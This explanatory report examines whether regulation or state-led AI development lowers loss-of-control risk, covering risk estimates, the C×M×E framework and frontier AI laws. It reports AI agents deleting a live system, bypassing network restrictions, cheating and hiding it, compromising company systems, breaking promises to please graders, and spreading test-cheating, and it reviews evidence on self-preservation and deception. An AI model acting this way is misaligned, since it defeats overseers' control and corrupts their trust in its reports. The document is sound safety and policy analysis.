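# Whether regulation or government-led development reduces the risk of losing control of advanced AI

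## What is loss of control, and how could policy prevent it?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised outcome in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This definition follows the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern long before modern AI existed. It has revived because frontier developers (the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time) now build agents, which are systems that plan, use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some experts think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, while others find it implausible, and estimates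 of its probability vary accordingly.

Many people who take the danger seriously want governments to act. A government could regulate private developers, order them to slow down, or take charge of development itself. Any of these might lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how a system would get out of control.

### What counts as loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews definitions of loss of control in the literature and finds that they differ along several axes and could cover quite different ranges of outcomes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a looser definition than Bengio's in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel applies the term wherever people can no longer count on being able to steer an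 autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it off. An agent that slipped its restrictions for a few hours might meet that definition, but it would not meet Bengio's if its operators could easily shut it down. Bengio's stricter definition is better for comparing policies because it picks out the harm that is hard to undo. It also covers systems that actively undermine control, and excludes the slower process in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions to AI.

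Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm and the system does what that person wants, such as writing a scam or helping with a cyberattack. In the standard loss-of-control scenario, no human wants the result. The two can overlap, since someone could instruct a system to escape oversight, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human restrictions.

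Ordinary malfunction is more closely related to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues classify under "risks from malfunctions", alongside unreliability. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical malfunction from December 2025. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The harm was real but temporary. Loss of control in the strict sense would require a far more capable system that used its abilities to defeat the people trying to correct it.

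### Misalignment, internal deployment and recursive self-improvement

The usual explanation for why an AI system might resist correction without being asked to is misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Developers train models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a model will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the same spot in a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned the wrong aim. Its training performance did not reveal this, because reaching the spot and collecting the coin had required the same behaviour. A much more capable system with a mistaken aim might give false information, hide what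 it had done or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that aim.

The risk of losing control depends partly on where a model is deployed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Apollo Research, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Developers often use a model this way before releasing it, and sometimes never release it. For example, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an unreleased OpenAI model that produced a machine-verified resolution of Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow. The world's most powerful systems are therefore likely to be in use inside a company while outsiders know only their predecessors. A misaligned model in that position would have unusual opportunities. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the examples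 of a model that starts an unauthorised deployment within the company and a model that tries to poison its successor.

Losing control of a successor system is a current concern because AI already does part of the work of building AI. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no system can yet design and develop its own successor without human help, but a partial form of recursive self-improvement already exists. Hobbhahn reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. As that share rises, people check less of the process that shapes the next model, and a flaw in one model can pass to the next.

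Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The activity stopped, so this was not loss of control in the strict sense. However, Bengio and colleagues had judged in February 2026, before these events, that then-current systems posed no immediate risk of it.

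### Three factors

For loss of control to come about through misalignment, three things have to go wrong. Somebody has to build a system able to escape control. The system has to be misaligned. And the people around it have to fail to catch and contain it. Written as probabilities over some fixed period, say ten years:

P(loss of control) = C × M × E

C (capability) is the chance that a developer builds such a system in the period. M (misalignment) is the chance that the system is misaligned, given that it exists. E (escape) is the chance that nobody catches and contains it, given that it exists and is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues use a similar division into sufficient capabilities, harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment, which they define as how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. These environmental factors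 and the quality of monitoring all affect E.

The figures below are purely illustrative. They show how the multiplication behaves and estimate nothing.

| Case | C | M | E | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Delay makes a capable system half as likely within the period | 25% | 20% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Better training halves misalignment | 50% | 10% | 30% | 1.5% |
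| Better training, but monitoring gets much worse | 50% | 10% | 70% | 3.5% |

Halving any one factor halves the total, so a policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. But a policy that improves one factor can worsen another, and in the last row the harm outweighs the gain. The gain from delay is temporary, because the capable system may still arrive after the period ends, with M and E unchanged. The factors also influence each other. According to the UN Panel, a more capable misaligned system may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what it does, so E probably rises as systems improve, unless safeguards improve too.

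The product is the probability of loss of control in general. Many forecasters prefer a narrower figure, takeover risk, which is the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently seize power from humans.

The breakdown also helps explain a dispute over the OpenAI incident. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a flaw in the model and sidelines corporate liability, a well-tried remedy. The Panel's gravest concern is M, while its critics want attention on E. The positions are closer than the titles suggest. The Panel calls neglected basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and since the factors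 multiply, a failure of oversight does not rule out a failure of alignment. The disagreement still matters for policy because it determines whether a government should press first for better training methods or for tighter security and clearer liability.

### Five ways a policy can act

The simplest thing a policy can do is delay the arrival of a highly capable system. Delay is useful if someone uses the time to reduce M or E before the system arrives, and much of that work remains to be done. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, and calls even that generous. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra notes that both OpenAI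 and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success) to improve safety.

A government can also compel developers to take more care than they would by choice. A company under competitive pressure may skimp on safeguards that are slow or expensive to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules should often address a developer's procedures and activities as a whole instead of the properties of a single model. Its examples include how a developer handles secret algorithms and monitors for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. More care in training would lower M, and more care over permissions, security and monitoring would lower E.

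Some policies aim to make dangers visible because companies hold much of the relevant evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Self-reporting has limits, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that developers host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. This information affects the three factors only if it reaches someone willing and able to act on it.

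A law can provide visibility without a power to stop. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, two American state laws require developers to disclose what frontier models can do but give regulators no power to halt deployment. A power to stop can lower C if the authority uses it before a dangerous system exists, or E if used after somebody notices a problem. Just Security considers computing power the most promising lever, because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips that frontier models need.

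Finally, a policy can change the number of competing projects. If three developers each carry the illustrative 3% risk independently, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. The true figure would be lower because developers share methods, and therefore mistakes, so their risks overlap. Competition also limits the time developers can devote to safety. A developer with a long lead over its nearest rival can use some of that time for safety work, but one with a lead of a few weeks mostly cannot. Policies can also affect competition unintentionally. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, a summary of the older debate, cites a 2015 argument by Kaushal and Nolan that rules on advanced AI would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt them.

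### The strategies

The proposals now in circulation combine these five mechanisms in different proportions, and they fall into three broad strategies.

Civilian-use regulation sets binding rules for private developers and for the commercial release and use of AI, but not for military or other state use. It works mainly by making developers take more care and making their work more visible, and sometimes adds a power to stop that work. As early as 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox suggested review boards for AI research, modeled on those that oversee medical studies. A persistent worry about any such body is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms or groups it is meant to restrain.

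A mandated slowdown is meant to gain time. The milder form, called pacing, slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The rule might set a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to improve later models, or a compute cap, which limits the computing power a developer may spend on AI research or training. Stricter versions pause or forbid development. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists, among the responses to the OpenAI incident, a bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Every version faces the problem of how many developers take part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that the company wants a verifiable mechanism covering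 several laboratories in several countries.

In government-led development, a state owns, directs or merges the projects that build the most advanced AI. This could reduce the number of competitors, and it would give whoever decides to build the AI the power to stop. Kaushal and Nolan's alternative to regulation was government funding, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project", for projects that met particular criteria. This is related to government-led development, but funding alone leaves ownership and daily decisions with the developer, so it falls short of what most people now mean by a state-led project.

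### Why a good rule for misuse may miss

Rules against misuse can naturally be applied at the point where users get access to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes access controls, such as user verification and tiered access, that govern who can use a model and which capabilities they can reach. A would-be attacker who cannot get an account cannot use that model. Testing before public release works on similar logic, because customers cannot misuse a model until it is released.

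Loss of control can happen before an AI system is released. The agents in the OpenAI incident were still in training and evaluation, and Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught what they did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because what a company does privately with its best systems determines which products exist later and how soon. It also finds that current frontier rules only partly cover internal deployment, even though they target risks that arise there. Bollinger and colleagues point out that risk-based regulation assumes foreseeable harms and that other approaches learn from experience after deployment, but that loss of control may be irreversible, so the first lesson could come too late to use.

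Some tools do serve both purposes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers that watch for undesired behaviour can address misalignment as well as misuse, and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, restrains the model whoever is using it. But the overlap depends on where a developer applies these tools. A law could require excellent filters on every public product, and substantially cut AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, while the company runs the model it uses to build its next one without them. C, M and E would then all remain unchanged.

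## How likely is loss of control thought to be?

Estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe range from effectively zero to near certainty, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field. Few of these estimates are for loss of control itself. Researchers and forecasters usually estimate the probability of human extinction, permanent disempowerment or an AI takeover, with different dates and conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that experts did not agree on how likely loss of control is, and estimates given in 2026 still differ widely.

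### Surveys of researchers

The best-known survey figure is a median of 5%, from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

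According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and three of the medians were 5%. The fourth was 10%, for a question about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than the outcomes themselves. But different people answered the two questions, and people tend to give round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%, and a twofold difference between survey results may mean very little.

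The estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got a 15% response rate, so worried researchers may be overrepresented, although Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias. Selection can have a much larger effect than that. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a similar question, the median answer before the event was about 50%.

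More recent surveys mostly measure concern instead of probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey with open-ended questions, in which only about 3% of researchers raised existential risk unprompted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. These results are compatible, because a researcher might think extinction has a 5% chance, name misinformation when asked for a worry, and still consider 5%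 high enough to want a slowdown.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, and almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Since the models learned from what people have written on the subject, their answers are hardly independent evidence.

### Forecasters and named individuals

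In a forecasting survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI loosely describes the participants as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate, which is some reason to trust them on the speed of progress but much weaker evidence that they can judge the odds of an unprecedented event.

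The starkest recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview of 16 November, he said the risk of an AI takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if developers do not slow down.

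Christiano thinks recursive self-improvement could speed up progress so much that people become unable to control what they are producing. He argues that slowing down at that point would be hard because security at the leading developers is weak, so someone could steal the models or methods and carry on. He also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's view changed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

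Christiano's 10% is an order-of-magnitude estimate, so it supports only rough calculations. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence in that time is at most one in three, then a 10% takeover risk implies that such a system, once built, would take over at least 30% of the time. In terms of the product C × M × E, C is at most about 33% and M × E is at least about 30%. Someone could reject his conclusion by disputing either number.

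Others who expect fast progress are less pessimistic about the coming year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity will effectively lose control over the future during 2027.

At the low end, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess but thinks catastrophe "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that existential-risk claims lack empirical support, that capabilities had shown no inflection point, and that job losses, bias and concentrated computing power deserve attention first because people can already observe them. The claim about capabilities relied on data through 2025 and is now out of date, because AI progress sped up sharply in 2026. The lack of direct evidence is a better argument.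 Nobody has observed an AI system permanently escape human control, so every estimate has to be extrapolated from milder failures or from theory.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The table sets out what several prominent figures measure.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
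| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | None |
| Paul Christiano | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | None |
| Paul Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover | Three years | AI companies fail to take proactive steps |
| A researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given | None |
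| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | The expected outcome | Extinction | None given | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods |

The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), and the Anthropic researcher's figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is the source for MIRI's position.

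The events in the table overlap but are not the same. An AI takeover is a form of loss of control. Extinction might or might not follow a takeover, and it could also come from misuse without any loss of control. Amodei explained in a 2023 interview that his range combines failures of the model with misuse by people, so it is too broad to serve as an estimate of loss of control. The events can also happen at different times. Mowshowitz distinguishes among a visible takeover, everyone's death, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could expect the point of no return in 2028 and extinction in 2040, or not at all.

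The time period an estimate covers matters just as much. Bensinger and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at "more than 50%". Axios gives a more recent figure of 10–20%. Some of the variation could come from differences in the time spans and events, and some could be noise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is just reporting a gut feeling.

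Some forecasts are also conditional. MIRI's view concerns what happens if someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods. An unconditional forecast must multiply that risk by the chance that someone does so. If the conditional risk were 90%, for example, and the chance of anyone building such a system in the next decade were 10%, this route would contribute a risk of 9% over the decade. A reader who saw only "90%" and "9%" might think that the two forecasters disagreed completely. The 2023 survey's finding is conditional too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but respondents were asked to assume that AI could outperform humans at every task.

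The most important condition for policy is how people respond to the danger. An unconditional estimate already averages over possible responses:

P(takeover) = P(slowdown) × P(takeover given a slowdown) + P(no slowdown) × P(takeover given no slowdown)

Christiano's 10% allows for some chance that developers slow down, and he puts the risk "significantly" higher if they go at full speed. For instance, if a slowdown were as likely as not, an overall risk of 10% could come from a 4% risk with a slowdown and a 16% risk without one. A low overall estimate is therefore a poor argument against regulation when the forecaster reached it by expecting regulation. Reports of such estimates often leave out the condition or the time period. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's 50% as the chance of disaster if developers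 press ahead as fast as they can, but doesn't say over what period.

### Experiments on reward-seeking and cheating

Surveys mostly collect opinions, so evidence of how AI systems behave is also useful. Two experiments from 2026 bear directly on misalignment. Both involve systems that learn or decide to meet a test's criteria rather than do what the person who set it wanted.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models that aim for whatever is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. Such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

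Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the grader's preferences influence a model more than its developers' do, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second. The difference between the two rates measures how far the grader's supposed preferences drive the behaviour.

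The researchers ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

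On 14 coding evaluations with documents about harmless style choices, such as quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. Sensitivity to the other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority. They also found that a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader after training to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points before.

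This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the wrong aim, which is the M in the product. It is much weaker evidence about the models people use, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the tasks were all in coding. A reward-seeking model may not aim to escape control. The worry is what it would do when its work isn't being graded, or when it could get more reward by taking over the grading than by doing the work. Such a model would do well on alignment tests, which supports Cotra's doubts about them.

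In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments in which groups of agents, 20,111 agents in total, were given programming problems that included a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and the record nearly always labelled them as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work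 of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some of the results are more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents lowered the networks' cheating rate after three rounds to 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating is not inevitable, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

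Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating on a test is also very different from taking over. The experiments are relevant to loss of control because how a model behaves alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, and developers now run agents in large groups, including those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If bad behaviour spreads between agents, then M is higher than tests of single agents suggest. E may be higher too, since catching one agent does not necessarily stop the others.

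### The October 2026 evidence review

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They identified eight properties that the main theoretical accounts of how AI might escape control rely on. They then chose 19 empirical studies of these properties and assessed how good the evidence was.

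Three authors independently scored each study on whether it measures the property it claims to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its results carry over to the real world. Each score could be "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Mostly cautious scores made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the findings, and mostly "reasonable" scores made it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The authors then combined the studies of each property into an overall judgement and worked out how the results would change with a stricter or more generous scorer.

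| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong aim) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
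| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing its own circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
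| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Some studies count towards more than one property. None of them earned a "reasonable" score for carrying over to the real world.

Uuk and colleagues say that "weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it should not be read as "unlikely". They also point out that some of the evidence may never get much better. A fully realistic test of whether an AI system can copy itself out of its developer's control, for example, would be too dangerous to run responsibly.

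The bigger problem is the review's age. It covers studies up to August 2025 and models available up to the middle of that year, so it leaves out both of the 2026 experiments and the July break-in. Its verdict on situational awareness looks particularly dated. Højmark and colleagues avoided simply telling models what the grader wanted because a capable model might recognise this as a test, and they give examples of models doing so. Newer studies of reward hacking are larger and better controlled, but they still use artificial coding tasks, so by the review's standards they would probably not settle what happens in the real world.

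Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in evaluation, and warn against both dismissing the risk and reacting with short-term alarm. They argue that regulators should not divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, or demand the same standard of proof for every risk, since loss of control has a more complicated causal structure than most. They want more realistic test environments, incident reporting and independent evaluators, and would give priority to tests of whether models behave deceptively over tests that ask models about themselves.

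### What people disagree about

People who know the same evidence reach very different estimates, even after allowing for different definitions, partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Bensinger and colleagues argue that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones, which would put M close to 100%. Christiano is less certain, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution along the way.

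One argument for optimism is that today's models mostly behave well. How much this matters was one of the main disagreements between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The reward-seeking results weaken this argument, because they show that a model can behave well for the wrong reason. But they do not show that every model does, and the differences between models in Vaid's experiments suggest that training choices could matter a lot.

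People also disagree about speed. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. These differences strongly affect risk estimates for the next year or two, but they explain less of the gap in long-run estimates, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 still has to decide whether it will be safe. Even in the short term, raising C from 20% to 50% multiplies the risk by only 2.5. That is far too little to explain the difference between LeCun's view and that of the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. Most of that difference must come from M and E.

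The third disagreement is about whether smaller failures will give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* compares a scenario in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable with one in which increasingly capable systems gradually take over more of the work. It considers the sudden scenario less likely, though not impossible, and expects some warning signs if the world is heading that way. If that is right, developers and governments may be able to reduce M and E as they go. If the change is sudden, they would have to get the safeguards right beforehand. People would also have to act on the warning signs, and Christiano doubts that current institutions would recognise the danger and respond in time.

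## Do rules on commercial AI cover the most dangerous systems?

As of December 2026, the main laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models. All four regimes mention loss of control, and the state laws apply to some of what a developer does with a model before release. But they mainly require developers to write plans and report on them. None gives a regulator a clear power to halt a model that a developer uses only internally, and all of them exclude much of what governments do with AI.

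### Three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the important duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

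Those duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
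- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The last item describes loss of control without using the term, and loss of control could easily lead to the second. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense without being on sale.

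A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

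The weak point of SB 53 is that developers write their own frameworks. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could promise very little and still comply fully. It may even have a reason to promise little, because it can be fined for breaking its promises.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and its rules on internal use, match California's almost word for word. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

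One clause of the New York text bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Although this resembles a licensing requirement, the clause doesn't let the regulator refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

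In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, mostly copies the other two but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

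The audit matters for loss of control because an outsider will have a legal right to check whether a company follows its own rules on internal use. But the auditor checks only compliance, so a company with lenient rules could pass while running a dangerous model. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

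Until those audits begin, regulators have few ways to discover a violation that a company doesn't report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement in California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something odd while training a model might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

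### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

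The Act mentions loss of control only in its recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties. The code of practice, published in July 2025, lists it as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

The European Commission has much stronger powers than the American states. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability to others, so they might not stop the developer from using the model in its own research.

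| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
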